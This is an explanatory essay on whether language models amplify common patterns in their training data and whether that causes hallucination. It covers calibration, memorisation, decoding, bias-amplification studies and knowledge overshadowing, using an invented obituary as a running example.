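# Why machine learning models amplify patterns in their training data, and whether hallucination results from it

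## What models learn from data and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word and writes by picking words from those probabilities, one at a time. Developers train it on enormous collections of human writing. The model reproduces patterns from that writing and sometimes amplifies them, so that they appear more often or more strongly in its output than in the training data. Models also hallucinate, which means they present plausible but false or unsupported statements as fact. Current models still do this, though less often than early ones. Amplification might contribute to hallucination, since a model that exaggerates what is common might lose what is rare and fill the gap with something false. Whether that happens depends first on how training shapes the model's probabilities.

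### Fitting probabilities to text

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network predicts each word in a very large body of text from the words before it. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which may be fragments of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates the step with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network computes a score for each word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

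Training then compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next. The log-loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it was "that", the loss is about 2.53. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next word at every position.

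Average log-loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true proportions, so pretraining does not in itself reward amplification. Suppose that "he" follows a certain phrase in 70% of cases and "she" in 30%, and that the model gives "he" the probability q. Its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which reaches its minimum of 0.61 when q is 0.7. A model that exaggerates the pattern and gives "he" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, and the loss grows without limit as q approaches 1. A real network may still miss the minimum because its data and capacity are finite.

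This also produces a second property, calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 claims a probability of 70%, it is calibrated at that level if about 70 of them are true, and overconfident if only 50 are. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster who is right about rain on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of it. They also give a short argument for why pretraining should produce calibration. If multiplying a whole group of the model's probabilities by some factor would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum, and a sufficiently flexible network can make that adjustment. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, measured at a single threshold, but tests have often found pretrained models well calibrated in stronger senses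 too.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong most of the time. If a model has no information about the birthdays of 365 strangers, it can guess one date for each and give each guess a probability of 1/365. On average, one guess will be right and 364 will be wrong, which matches the probability the model gave.

### A birthday in an obituary

In an invented example, a local newspaper prints an obituary of a retired bus driver, Ida Renshaw, that gives her birthday as 14 March. No other text mentions her birthday, and one copy of the obituary ends up in a model's training data. When the model reaches the words "Ida Renshaw was born on", it has already learned from millions of similar sentences that a date comes next. With no other information, it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, and the loss on the true date is ln 365, about 5.9. If training on this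 sentence raised the probability of 14 March to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.1. Storing the date would therefore reduce the loss, but only on one sentence in a corpus that may run to trillions of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the same work, contrast one-off facts of this kind with Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places and which models seldom get wrong.

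English nouns that end in a consonant and "y" form their plural in "-ies", as in "party" and "parties". A model that has learned this rule can apply it to a newly coined word. This is generalisation, which means giving right answers on cases that were not in the training data. Renshaw's birthday follows from no rule and can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model can only learn it by memorisation, which means storing the particular example.

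*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this distinction by comparing how many bits it takes to encode a piece of text using a reference model, which captures the language at large, with how many it takes when the trained model is available as well. The difference is what the trained model has memorised about that text in particular. Encoding Renshaw's date with a reference model that never saw the obituary takes log₂ 365 bits, about 8.5. With a trained model that gives 14 March a probability of 0.9, it takes only 0.15, so the trained model has memorised about 8.4 bits. Encoding "parties" takes almost no bits with either model, so the difference is close to zero, even though the word appeared in the training data thousands of times. For the same reason, a correct answer is poor evidence of memorisation, since a model that gives the value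 of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored it or worked it out.

The researchers also measured how much a model can memorise. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable weight). On ordinary text, models memorised until they reached this limit, then memorised less as they learned reusable patterns. The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure carries over to a model with 8 billion, that model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained one model of that size on roughly 7 terabytes of text, so many obituaries would not fit, even allowing for how well text compresses.

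A single network can still learn both rules and one-off facts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed a simplified learner whose training examples mostly follow a hidden rule, while a fraction carry random labels that stand for facts. A simple linear classifier could not do well on both at once, but learners with spare capacity could. The best of them recalled nearly all the random labels and still applied the rule well to new cases. Regularisation, a setting that penalises large weights, controlled the balance. Up to a point, increasing it improved the learner's use of the rule but worsened its recall of facts. Nothing in the training data marks an example as a fact to be kept, so the learner cannot distinguish a fact from an error, such as Renshaw's birthday from a misprint of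 it, when each appears only once.

### From probabilities to an answer

Decoding is the step that turns a pretrained model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so a top word with a probability of 0.44 appears every time, whereas random sampling picks it 44% of the time. Most systems fall between these extremes by using a temperature setting, which divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the example's four words almost equally likely. Some amplification can therefore come from a decoding setting after training, without any change to the model's weights.

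In Renshaw's case, suppose the model learned only a little from the obituary and gives a probability of 2% to 14 March, 3% to 3 June and the rest to other dates. Greedy decoding returns 3 June every time, while sampling returns a different date on most attempts. Either way, the reader sees one definite date but not its low probability. Kalai and colleagues saw answers vary like this in May 2025, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

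Before releasing a model, developers use post-training to turn it from a predictor of text into an assistant. Instruction tuning continues training with log-loss on a smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. Developers also collect preferences by having people mark one of two replies as better, then use reinforcement learning to make replies of the better kind more probable. Some rewards are automatic, for instance for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Because the target is now what earns approval rather than what usually comes next, the argument that training leads to calibration no longer applies. Histograms that OpenAI published in 2023 show that, on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities for its answers were close to how often those answers were correct before reinforcement learning, and further from it afterwards.

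Post-training reduces some errors, such as the common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a pretrained model repeats from its data. It can do less about Renshaw, because it cannot supply a date that the model did not store in pretraining unless the new examples include it. It can make the model more likely to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", or to look the date up if it has a search tool.

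### Three meanings of "hallucination"

Image researchers used the word "hallucination" before language researchers did. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in language research it first meant a machine translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, people also used the word for fluent but false statements about the world. All of these uses remain current, and they can be reduced to three tests for whether an output is a hallucination.

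Researchers judge whether an output is a hallucination by its truth, its support in the training data, or its agreement with the prompt. Kalai and colleagues use truth, and count plausible, confidently stated falsehoods as hallucinations whatever their origin. In the benchmark paper *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination should mean inconsistency with what the model had access to, and they treat errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. To illustrate disagreement with the prompt, Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary that says the regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says it was approved in 2019. Outputs that contradict the prompt are usually called intrinsic hallucinations, and those that the prompt can neither confirm nor refute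 are called extrinsic hallucinations.

An answer can be factually wrong and still agree with the model's training data or the user's input, which is why accuracy and hallucination need separate tests. Bang and colleagues describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, since Paris had held the Games, but it was not a hallucination because it matched the training data. In another of their examples, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", it is hallucinating despite naming the real host city, because the answer contradicts the document.

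The same can happen to Ida Renshaw. Except where noted in the table below, she was born on 14 March and the training data include her obituary, which gives that date.

| Case | False in the world | Unsupported by the training data | Contradicts the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born on 15 March and the obituary misprinted it; the model answers "14 March" | Yes | No | No |
| The training data lack the obituary; the model guesses "14 March" | No | Yes | No |
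| A user pastes a note that gives 2 May and asks what the note states; the model answers "14 March" | No | No | Yes |
| The model answers "3 June" | Yes | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues propose a single scheme to accommodate the disagreement. Whoever runs a test must specify a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that reference world. This forces people to state their assumptions, but it leaves the choice of reference world open, and that choice affects which outputs count as hallucinations. Support in the training data is also hard to check. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that for popular question sets such as TriviaQA, researchers generally haven't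 established that a model's pretraining data contain the answers.

The choice of definition can partly decide whether amplification causes hallucination. Suppose that a false belief is common on the web and a model repeats it even more often than the web does. Under the test of truth, amplification has produced hallucinations, but under Bang and colleagues' test it has not, because a statement with support anywhere in the training data does not count. A test of truth alone also misses the lucky guess in the table, even though the same process produces lucky and unlucky guesses. The two tests agree more closely if the training data contain no errors, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs, because a false statement then cannot have support in the data. Below, "hallucination" means a plausible statement, false or unsupported, that a model presents as fact, unless a study defines it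 more narrowly.

### Reproducing, amplifying and suppressing a pattern

A model can reproduce, amplify or suppress a pattern in its training data. If 70% of the training sentences that begin "The professor said that" continue with "he", a model that continues them with "he" 70% of the time has reproduced the pattern. A model that does so 90% of the time has amplified it, and one that does so 50% of the time has suppressed it. The same terms apply to facts. A model that answers "14 March" whenever someone asks about Renshaw has reproduced the date from the obituary, and a model that has lost the date has suppressed it.

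Suppression alone can accompany more hallucination. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that protects privacy by limiting the influence of any single example and adding noise. They took GPT-J, an older model whose pretraining data are public, trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, and had it write articles from their titles. On AI topics too recent for the original training data, the original articles supported 37.7% of the model's claims with ordinary training, 33.8% with mild privacy protection and 31.6% with stricter protection, though the gap for mild protection was not statistically significant. The private models wrote incorrect content in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. Their probabilities had become flatter, the opposite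 of what exaggeration would cause. But they tended to repeat the same false claims from one attempt to the next, so the lost probability may not have spread evenly.

That last detail shows why the issue is hard to settle by definition. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the correct date loses goes to other dates. If it goes mostly to dates that were already common in the data, and raises their probability above their frequency there, then suppressing the rare fact and amplifying the common pattern are the same event. If it is spread across dates in proportion to their frequency in the data, the model has amplified nothing. It has reproduced the pattern that a date follows the words "was born on", and it has no way to get the date right.

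Researchers can test whether hallucination comes from amplification in cases like Ida Renshaw's by comparing the wrong dates a model gives for people like her with the dates in comparable sentences of its training data. If amplification contributes, common dates should make up a larger share of the errors than of the dates in those sentences.

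## The view that models exaggerate common patterns

Some researchers hold that machine learning models exaggerate the majority patterns in their training data, pushing them closer to unanimity and getting minority cases wrong. The usual measure is bias amplification, the rate at which a pattern appears in a model's output minus its rate in the training data. For the professors whose share of "he" rose from 70% to 90%, it is 20 percentage points. A negative figure means the model suppresses the pattern. "Bias" here means any lopsided share, harmful or not.

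Zhao, Wang and colleagues proposed this measure in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) for systems that label photographs. One system labelled the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's labels for new ones. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between the shares of women and men.) Amplification averaged 5.0 points over 212 activities, and 7.2 points over those where one sex made up more than 70% of the training cases. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, but for "serving" the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. For a second system, which labelled objects, the average was 3.6 points.

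### Majority choice and sampling

A model with perfectly accurate probabilities can still amplify a pattern, depending on how it uses them to choose its answers. Suppose a model has learned the true 70/30 split between "he" and "she" for professors, and must fill in the pronoun in 100 new sentences about 70 men and 30 women, with nothing to indicate the gender of each. If it samples at random from its probabilities, it writes "he" about 70 times. Sampling at a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 are squared to get 0.49 and 0.09, so the probability of "he" becomes 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable word, so it writes "he" all 100 times.

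| Per 100 sentences | "he" written | Correct | Women called "he" | Men called "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 70 | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84 | 64 | 25 | 11 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

A developer who chooses settings by accuracy alone will choose complete amplification. If "he" is correct in 70% of cases and the model writes "he" in a random share r of them, its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest when r is 1, meaning the model always writes "he". Log-loss discourages amplification because it scores all the probabilities the model assigns, whereas accuracy scores only one answer.

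The table also complicates the idea that amplification causes hallucination. Greedy decoding amplifies the pattern most, yet it produces 30 false statements, compared with 42 for sampling. However, all 30 are about the women, who make up less than a third of the professors.

With more than two possible answers, moderate sharpening can raise the probability of a correct minority answer that greedy decoding would never choose. In the earlier example of Ida Renshaw, the model gave 2% to her true birthday, 14 March, and 3% to 3 June. If it spreads the remaining 95% evenly over the other dates, a temperature of 0.5 raises 14 March to about 11% and 3 June to about 24%, because both were already more likely than any other date.

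Unlike the pronoun example, a photograph usually contains some evidence about who is cooking. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how much evidence it takes to stop the most accurate possible classifier from over-predicting the majority. In their setting, each of two classes produces measurements scattered around its own average in a bell curve, and D is the distance between the averages in units of that scatter. Their formula depends only on D and on the majority's share. For a majority of 70%, it gives the following results:

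- When D is 2, the classifier predicts the majority 73% of the time.
- When D is 1, it does so 83% of the time.
- When D is 0.5, it does so 96% of the time.

If the two classes are equally common, the over-prediction disappears. The researchers found roughly the expected pattern in real data. On a set of drug-use records where 78% belonged to the majority class and D was 0.86, a simple classifier over-predicted that class by 12 percentage points.

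Removing this kind of amplification always reduces accuracy, but the loss may be tiny. Zhao and colleagues added a rule that pulled their system's shares back towards those in the training data. On test photographs, the rule removed about 40% of the amplification, while accuracy on the labelling task fell from 24.14% to 24.01%. In many of the affected cases, the second choice must have been nearly as likely to be right as the first.

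### How training adds to the effect

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that an ideal classifier would not show. A classifier combines many features of its input, each with a learned weight. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, tends to give weakly informative features too much weight when there are few training examples. These errors cancel if the weak features favour both classes equally, but if most of them favour one class, the errors add up and the classifier predicts that class too often.

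The researchers tested this on artificial data in which the two classes were equally common, so a preference for the more common class could not be the cause. The classifier still favoured the class with more weak features pointing to it, though the effect faded as the training set grew. Removing such features reduced the bias without harming accuracy. In a network that classified faces in celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not, removing them eliminated 95% of the bias in the predictions.

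Amplification also depends on the order in which a network learns features. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, randomly divided the categories of a picture collection into a positive and a negative class. They then inverted more of the negative pictures than of the positive ones, so inversion was an unreliable hint to the class. Early in training, the network was accurate on pictures that fitted the hint and did badly on those that went against it, so amplification was strong. Amplification declined as the network learned to recognise what the pictures showed, then rose slightly towards the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the content of the picture was the hint, the network suppressed the bias early in training instead. In these experiments, amplification seems to require a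 hint that is easier to learn than the class itself.

Hall and colleagues then varied the network and its data. Amplification was lowest at a middle level of capacity, whether they changed the network's depth, width or regularisation strength. They suspect that a small network relies on the hint because it can learn little else, and that a large one learns both signals and uses the hint to become more confident. Minimising amplification took nearly three times as much regularisation as maximising accuracy, so a developer may have to accept lower accuracy to reduce amplification. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the network learned chance features of the sample instead of the real pattern.

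Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived related effects mathematically for ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. They compare two groups of data. The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the difference between the groups' prediction errors when each group has its own model. The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the difference when one model learns from both groups together. The main measure is their ratio:

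ADD = ODD / EDD

This ratio is called the amplification of difficulty disparity, and a value above 1 counts as amplification. For example, if two groups have errors of 0.10 and 0.15 with separate models, and 0.08 and 0.20 with a shared model, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.12 and the ratio is 2.4. The theory predicts each error from the sizes of the groups, the noise in their labels, and the numbers of features, parameters and examples. The ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large, though there may be a best regularisation strength or stopping time to avoid this. But the theory concerns unequal errors, and a group's errors can be larger without any pattern becoming more frequent in the output. It also covers only linear models, including a version that imitates the width of a neural network.

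### Repeated text and preference training

Language models reproduce repeated passages disproportionately often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They generated large amounts of text without a prompt and counted how often passages from the training data reappeared word for word. A passage that occurred ten times in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, rather than the ten times as often expected if the models had reproduced passages in proportion to their frequency in the data.

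The same steep relationship appeared under several sampling methods, including plain random sampling, so low temperature does not explain it. Doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled the copying at every level of repetition. A model trained without the duplicates produced about one-twentieth as much copied text.

Even the repeated passages appeared less often in the output than in the training data, so the models did not strictly amplify them. Passages that occurred once almost never appeared, which widened the relative gap between common and rare passages. Kandpal and colleagues left the cause open, but part of the explanation may be that the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words. If repetition raises the average probability of each of 25 words from 0.70 to 0.92, the whole passage becomes more than 900 times as likely. A large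 difference in copying could therefore come from a modest difference in what the model has learned, and a model that never reproduces Ida Renshaw's obituary unprompted might still give her birthday when asked.

Preference training can exaggerate in a more direct way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the psychological finding that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare a model's replies share this taste, the reward for a reply will reflect its quality plus a bonus for being typical. The researchers take the bonus to be α times the logarithm of the pretrained model's probability for that reply. Preference training usually also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best solution under both is then

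new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among replies of equal quality, the last factor is the same for all, so training raises the old probabilities to a power γ greater than 1. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 and changes a 70/30 split between two answers to 84/16. If β is a tenth of α, then γ is 11 and the minority answer practically disappears. Unlike a temperature setting, this change is in the model's weights, and it would occur even with a perfect training algorithm.

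Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus using 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. People still tended to rate the more typical reply as more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. These estimates use the average probability per word, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. They are good evidence that α is above zero, but they don't give γ for any particular model.

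Preference training also accounts for only part of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tulu 3, a family of open models, differed from one another at successive stages of training. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger fall came before preference training, and the formula does not cover it. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed templates that mark turns in a chat reduced variety even at high temperatures.

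Other models lose variety at other stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews a study in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test set got answers that all meant the same thing, however often the researchers asked. The paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché of AI fiction, stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A pattern can therefore look exaggerated compared with the web as a whole when the model is reproducing a smaller collection that it saw later.

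### Choosing what to compare

Research on image generators has raised the objection that apparent amplification can depend on which training examples the output is compared with. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts and was trained on public pictures and captions. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. The test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never gave the person's gender, but some training captions did, more often when that gender was unusual for the job. Among pictures of mechanics, for instance, 68% of those showing women had captions that gave the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions left gender out, 10% showed women,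 the same share as in the output.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 62 occupations, measuring how much further the generated pictures were from an even split of men and women than the training pictures. The average difference was 12.57 points when they used all captions that named the occupation. It fell to 8.66 points when they left out captions that gave the gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

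The last figure overstates the objection. Many of those captions say "man" or "woman", and the model followed them 98% of the time, so a close match was almost guaranteed. For captions without such words, the figure was 2.05 points, and the researchers could not fully explain what remained. In practice, people usually type short prompts, so they see the more lopsided pictures whatever the cause. Still, most of the apparent effect came from comparing the output with the wrong part of the data, and the same mistake is easy to make with text.

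Some tests of language models don't measure how often a pattern appears in the training data. One standard test, CrowS-Pairs, presents pairs of similar sentences and records how often a model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability, with 50% meaning no overall preference. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), models trained on different web collections scored between about 55% and 59%. Those scores show a modest lean towards stereotypes, but not whether it is stronger than the lean in the training text.

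Another common baseline is the real world. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the characters a model invents for various jobs with US workforce statistics. The odds of a female character rose at every stage of post-training, to 3.14 times those of the pretrained model by the end. If post-training only sharpened existing patterns, the characters in male-dominated jobs would have become more male. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the final model produced a larger share of women than the workforce has. Its wording also became more varied, unlike that of the Tulu 3 poems. Post-training can evidently strengthen or weaken a pattern, depending on what its examples and rewards favour.

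Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked whether fitting a model to data favours exaggeration in the first place. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. If the data split 70/30 between two answers, this happens 58% of the time. A model using greedy decoding always gives the same answer, so its answers would match 1.72 times as often as those in the data. The researchers put questions from three large opinion surveys to four small models and compared the answers with those of real respondents from the same demographic groups. Answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did, while the fourth model was close to the human level. On programming problems, two of the four models produced more varied solutions than humans did.

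The researchers then continued training on real survey answers, using ordinary log-loss. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. This happens because the gap in coincidence rates between a model and its data can never exceed the square root of the model's excess log-loss (its loss above the lowest possible value). As the excess loss approaches zero, exaggeration must therefore disappear. For example, a model that gives "he" a probability of 90% where the data have 70% has an excess loss of about 0.15, so the gap can be at most 0.39. The actual gap is 0.24.

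An imperfect fit still tends slightly towards exaggeration. If one training run arrives at 80/20 and another at 60/40, they average to the correct 70/30, but their coincidence rates of 68% and 52% average 60%, which is above the true 58%. Other errors can cancel or reverse this effect, and with very little data they sometimes did. A small amount of extra training could also increase the exaggeration. The model that began closest to the human level rose to 2.2 times that level on one survey before it recovered.

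The models weren't pretrained on these surveys, so the surveys can't show amplification in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues came closer by asking models to name a US state and comparing the answers with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When asked for one state, the models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a list of states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to the frequencies in RedPajama. This suggests that the proportions survive post-training even when single answers do not reflect them. The request for probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all the answers at once produced about as many different correct answers as asking for probabilities did.

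The objection from image generation applies here too, because most mentions of California in a text collection are not answers to a request for a state. But the test does show that amplification can occur without falsehood. Across 40 such questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, nearly all the models' answers were correct, including those they repeated far too often. Exaggeration can make an answer false only when the common answer is wrong for the question. One example is knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses the rarer one needed to answer the prompt.

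## The view that common facts displace rare ones

Knowledge overshadowing is the most direct case that amplification causes hallucination, because the answer a model gives too often is also the false one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The words "North Korea" are so strongly associated with the country's leader that "singer" hardly affects the answer. The error combines pieces of true statements, so removing falsehoods from the training data would not prevent it.

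### Two sets of facts and one answer

Zhang and colleagues define overshadowing with two sets of true statements that share most of their words. Suppose Ida Renshaw, the bus driver, shares her name with a famous singer born on 3 June. The training data contain many sentences like "Ida Renshaw, the singer, was born on 3 June" and one that reads "Ida Renshaw, the bus driver, was born on 14 March". The name and "was born on" are the shared words, while "singer" and "bus driver" are the distinguishing words. Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "3 June" when prompted for the bus driver's date of birth.

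The measure of overshadowing compares two rates. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives that same answer to the rarer prompt, where it is false. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR

If the model answers "3 June" to 90% of prompts about the singer and 45% of prompts about the bus driver, R is 45/90, or 50%. Without the division, a model that had learned neither birthday would score well, because it would seldom answer "3 June" for either person. HR does not count other wrong answers, such as "9 August".

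Overshadowing counts as amplification in the sense used for classifiers. Suppose the training data contain five statements about the singer for each one about the bus driver, so "3 June" is the answer in 83% of them. If prompts come in the same ratio, and the model answers every prompt about the singer correctly but also answers "3 June" to 60% of those about the bus driver, the date's share of the output rises to 93%, and the additional 10 percentage points are all false answers.

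### The log-linear law

To measure the effect under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues built statements from random tokens, so that no model could have seen the "facts" before. They varied three things:

- The popularity ratio P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and ran from 2:1 to 100:1.
- The length ratio L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing words. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, of which only "singer" is distinguishing, so L is 7.
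- The model size S is the number of parameters, and ran from 160 million to 13 billion.

The researchers say that they trained every model from scratch, although their appendix refers to fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the synthetic data. R rose in a straight line against the logarithm of each variable. For popularity, the law is

R = α log(P/P₀)

where α is the slope and P₀ is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. The laws for L and S have the same form. Multiplying P by ten therefore adds the same number of percentage points to R, whether P goes from 2 to 20 or from 10 to 100.

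The slope varies widely between tasks. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), measured R in existing models fine-tuned on invented facts. When the ratio rose from 10:1 to 100:1, R for Llama-2-7B rose from 45.7% to 70.5% on questions about when an event happened, a slope of about 25 points. For GPT-J, R rose by 47 points on questions about where an event happened but by 7 on questions about a person's gender.

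In 2025 the team used the lines fitted to synthetic data to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, which is 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%. This accuracy is impressive if it holds up, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier slopes, which differed almost sevenfold between two tasks for the same model.

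A logarithmic law must also break down at high ratios. The 2024 results on synthetic data show the ceiling:

| Model | R at 10:1 | R at 25:1 | R at 50:1 | R at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

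Llama-2's R rose by 21.5 points as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. At that rate, another tenfold increase would push R above 121%, meaning the model gave the common answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Real training data contain imbalances far larger than 100:1, so the relationship must flatten. Accuracy on real facts levels off too. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, a 2025 analysis of 81 references, found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count until about 1,000 citations, where it was already close to perfect.

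### How the distinguishing words lose their influence

Zhang and colleagues propose that the model's probabilities drift towards those it would give if the distinguishing words were missing. If the model had only the shared words, and was trained on five common statements for each rare one, log-loss would be lowest when it gave "3 June" a probability of 83% for both women. That matches the date's share of the training statements, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, so the model would answer "3 June" 100% of the time. On this account, the model first fails to use the evidence in the prompt, and this causes the amplification.

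Zhang and colleagues attribute a model's failure to use words that settle the answer to over-generalisation. They derive an upper limit on the model's expected error on the common statements, which falls as those statements become more numerous and the wording they share gets longer. But the limit doesn't apply to the rare statements, and a model can learn the common ones well without getting the rare ones wrong. Their 2024 experiments support the explanation more directly, because stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation, increased overshadowing. In Farné and colleagues' analysis, regularisation similarly made a model better at using rules but worse on facts.

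Another explanation is that models learn common statements before rare ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar synthetic data and measured R after every pass. R often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. At first the common statements account for most of the loss, so training mainly reduces errors on them. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements account for a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to reduce errors on them as well.

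This independent experiment confirms the effect but weakens the law, since R depends on when training stops. Higher popularity ratios led to faster recovery, partly because the experiment held the total amount of data fixed. By the sizes Huang and colleagues give, a set of 2.6 million tokens contains about 72,000 rare statements at a ratio of 5:1 but about 4,300 at 100:1, so the model had far fewer exceptions to learn at the higher ratio.

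Recovery also took many passes over the same statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that rare statements remain overshadowed in large models because the training data are too vast and varied for them to receive enough attention. Renshaw's obituary, which appears once, would be an example. In their experiments, recovery was indeed slower with larger datasets, and slower with ordinary language than with random tokens.

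The researchers then looked for the change inside the network. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, dividing its attention among them. Each synthetic prompt had five tokens, including one distinguishing token, which would receive 0.2 of the attention if it were divided evenly. Heads that gave this token more than 0.2 appeared as overshadowing faded, and some of them disappeared when overshadowing increased. Attention maps in *PRISM* (2026) show a similar pattern when a document contradicts what a model has stored. Attention spreads over general names and largely misses the words that contain the evidence.

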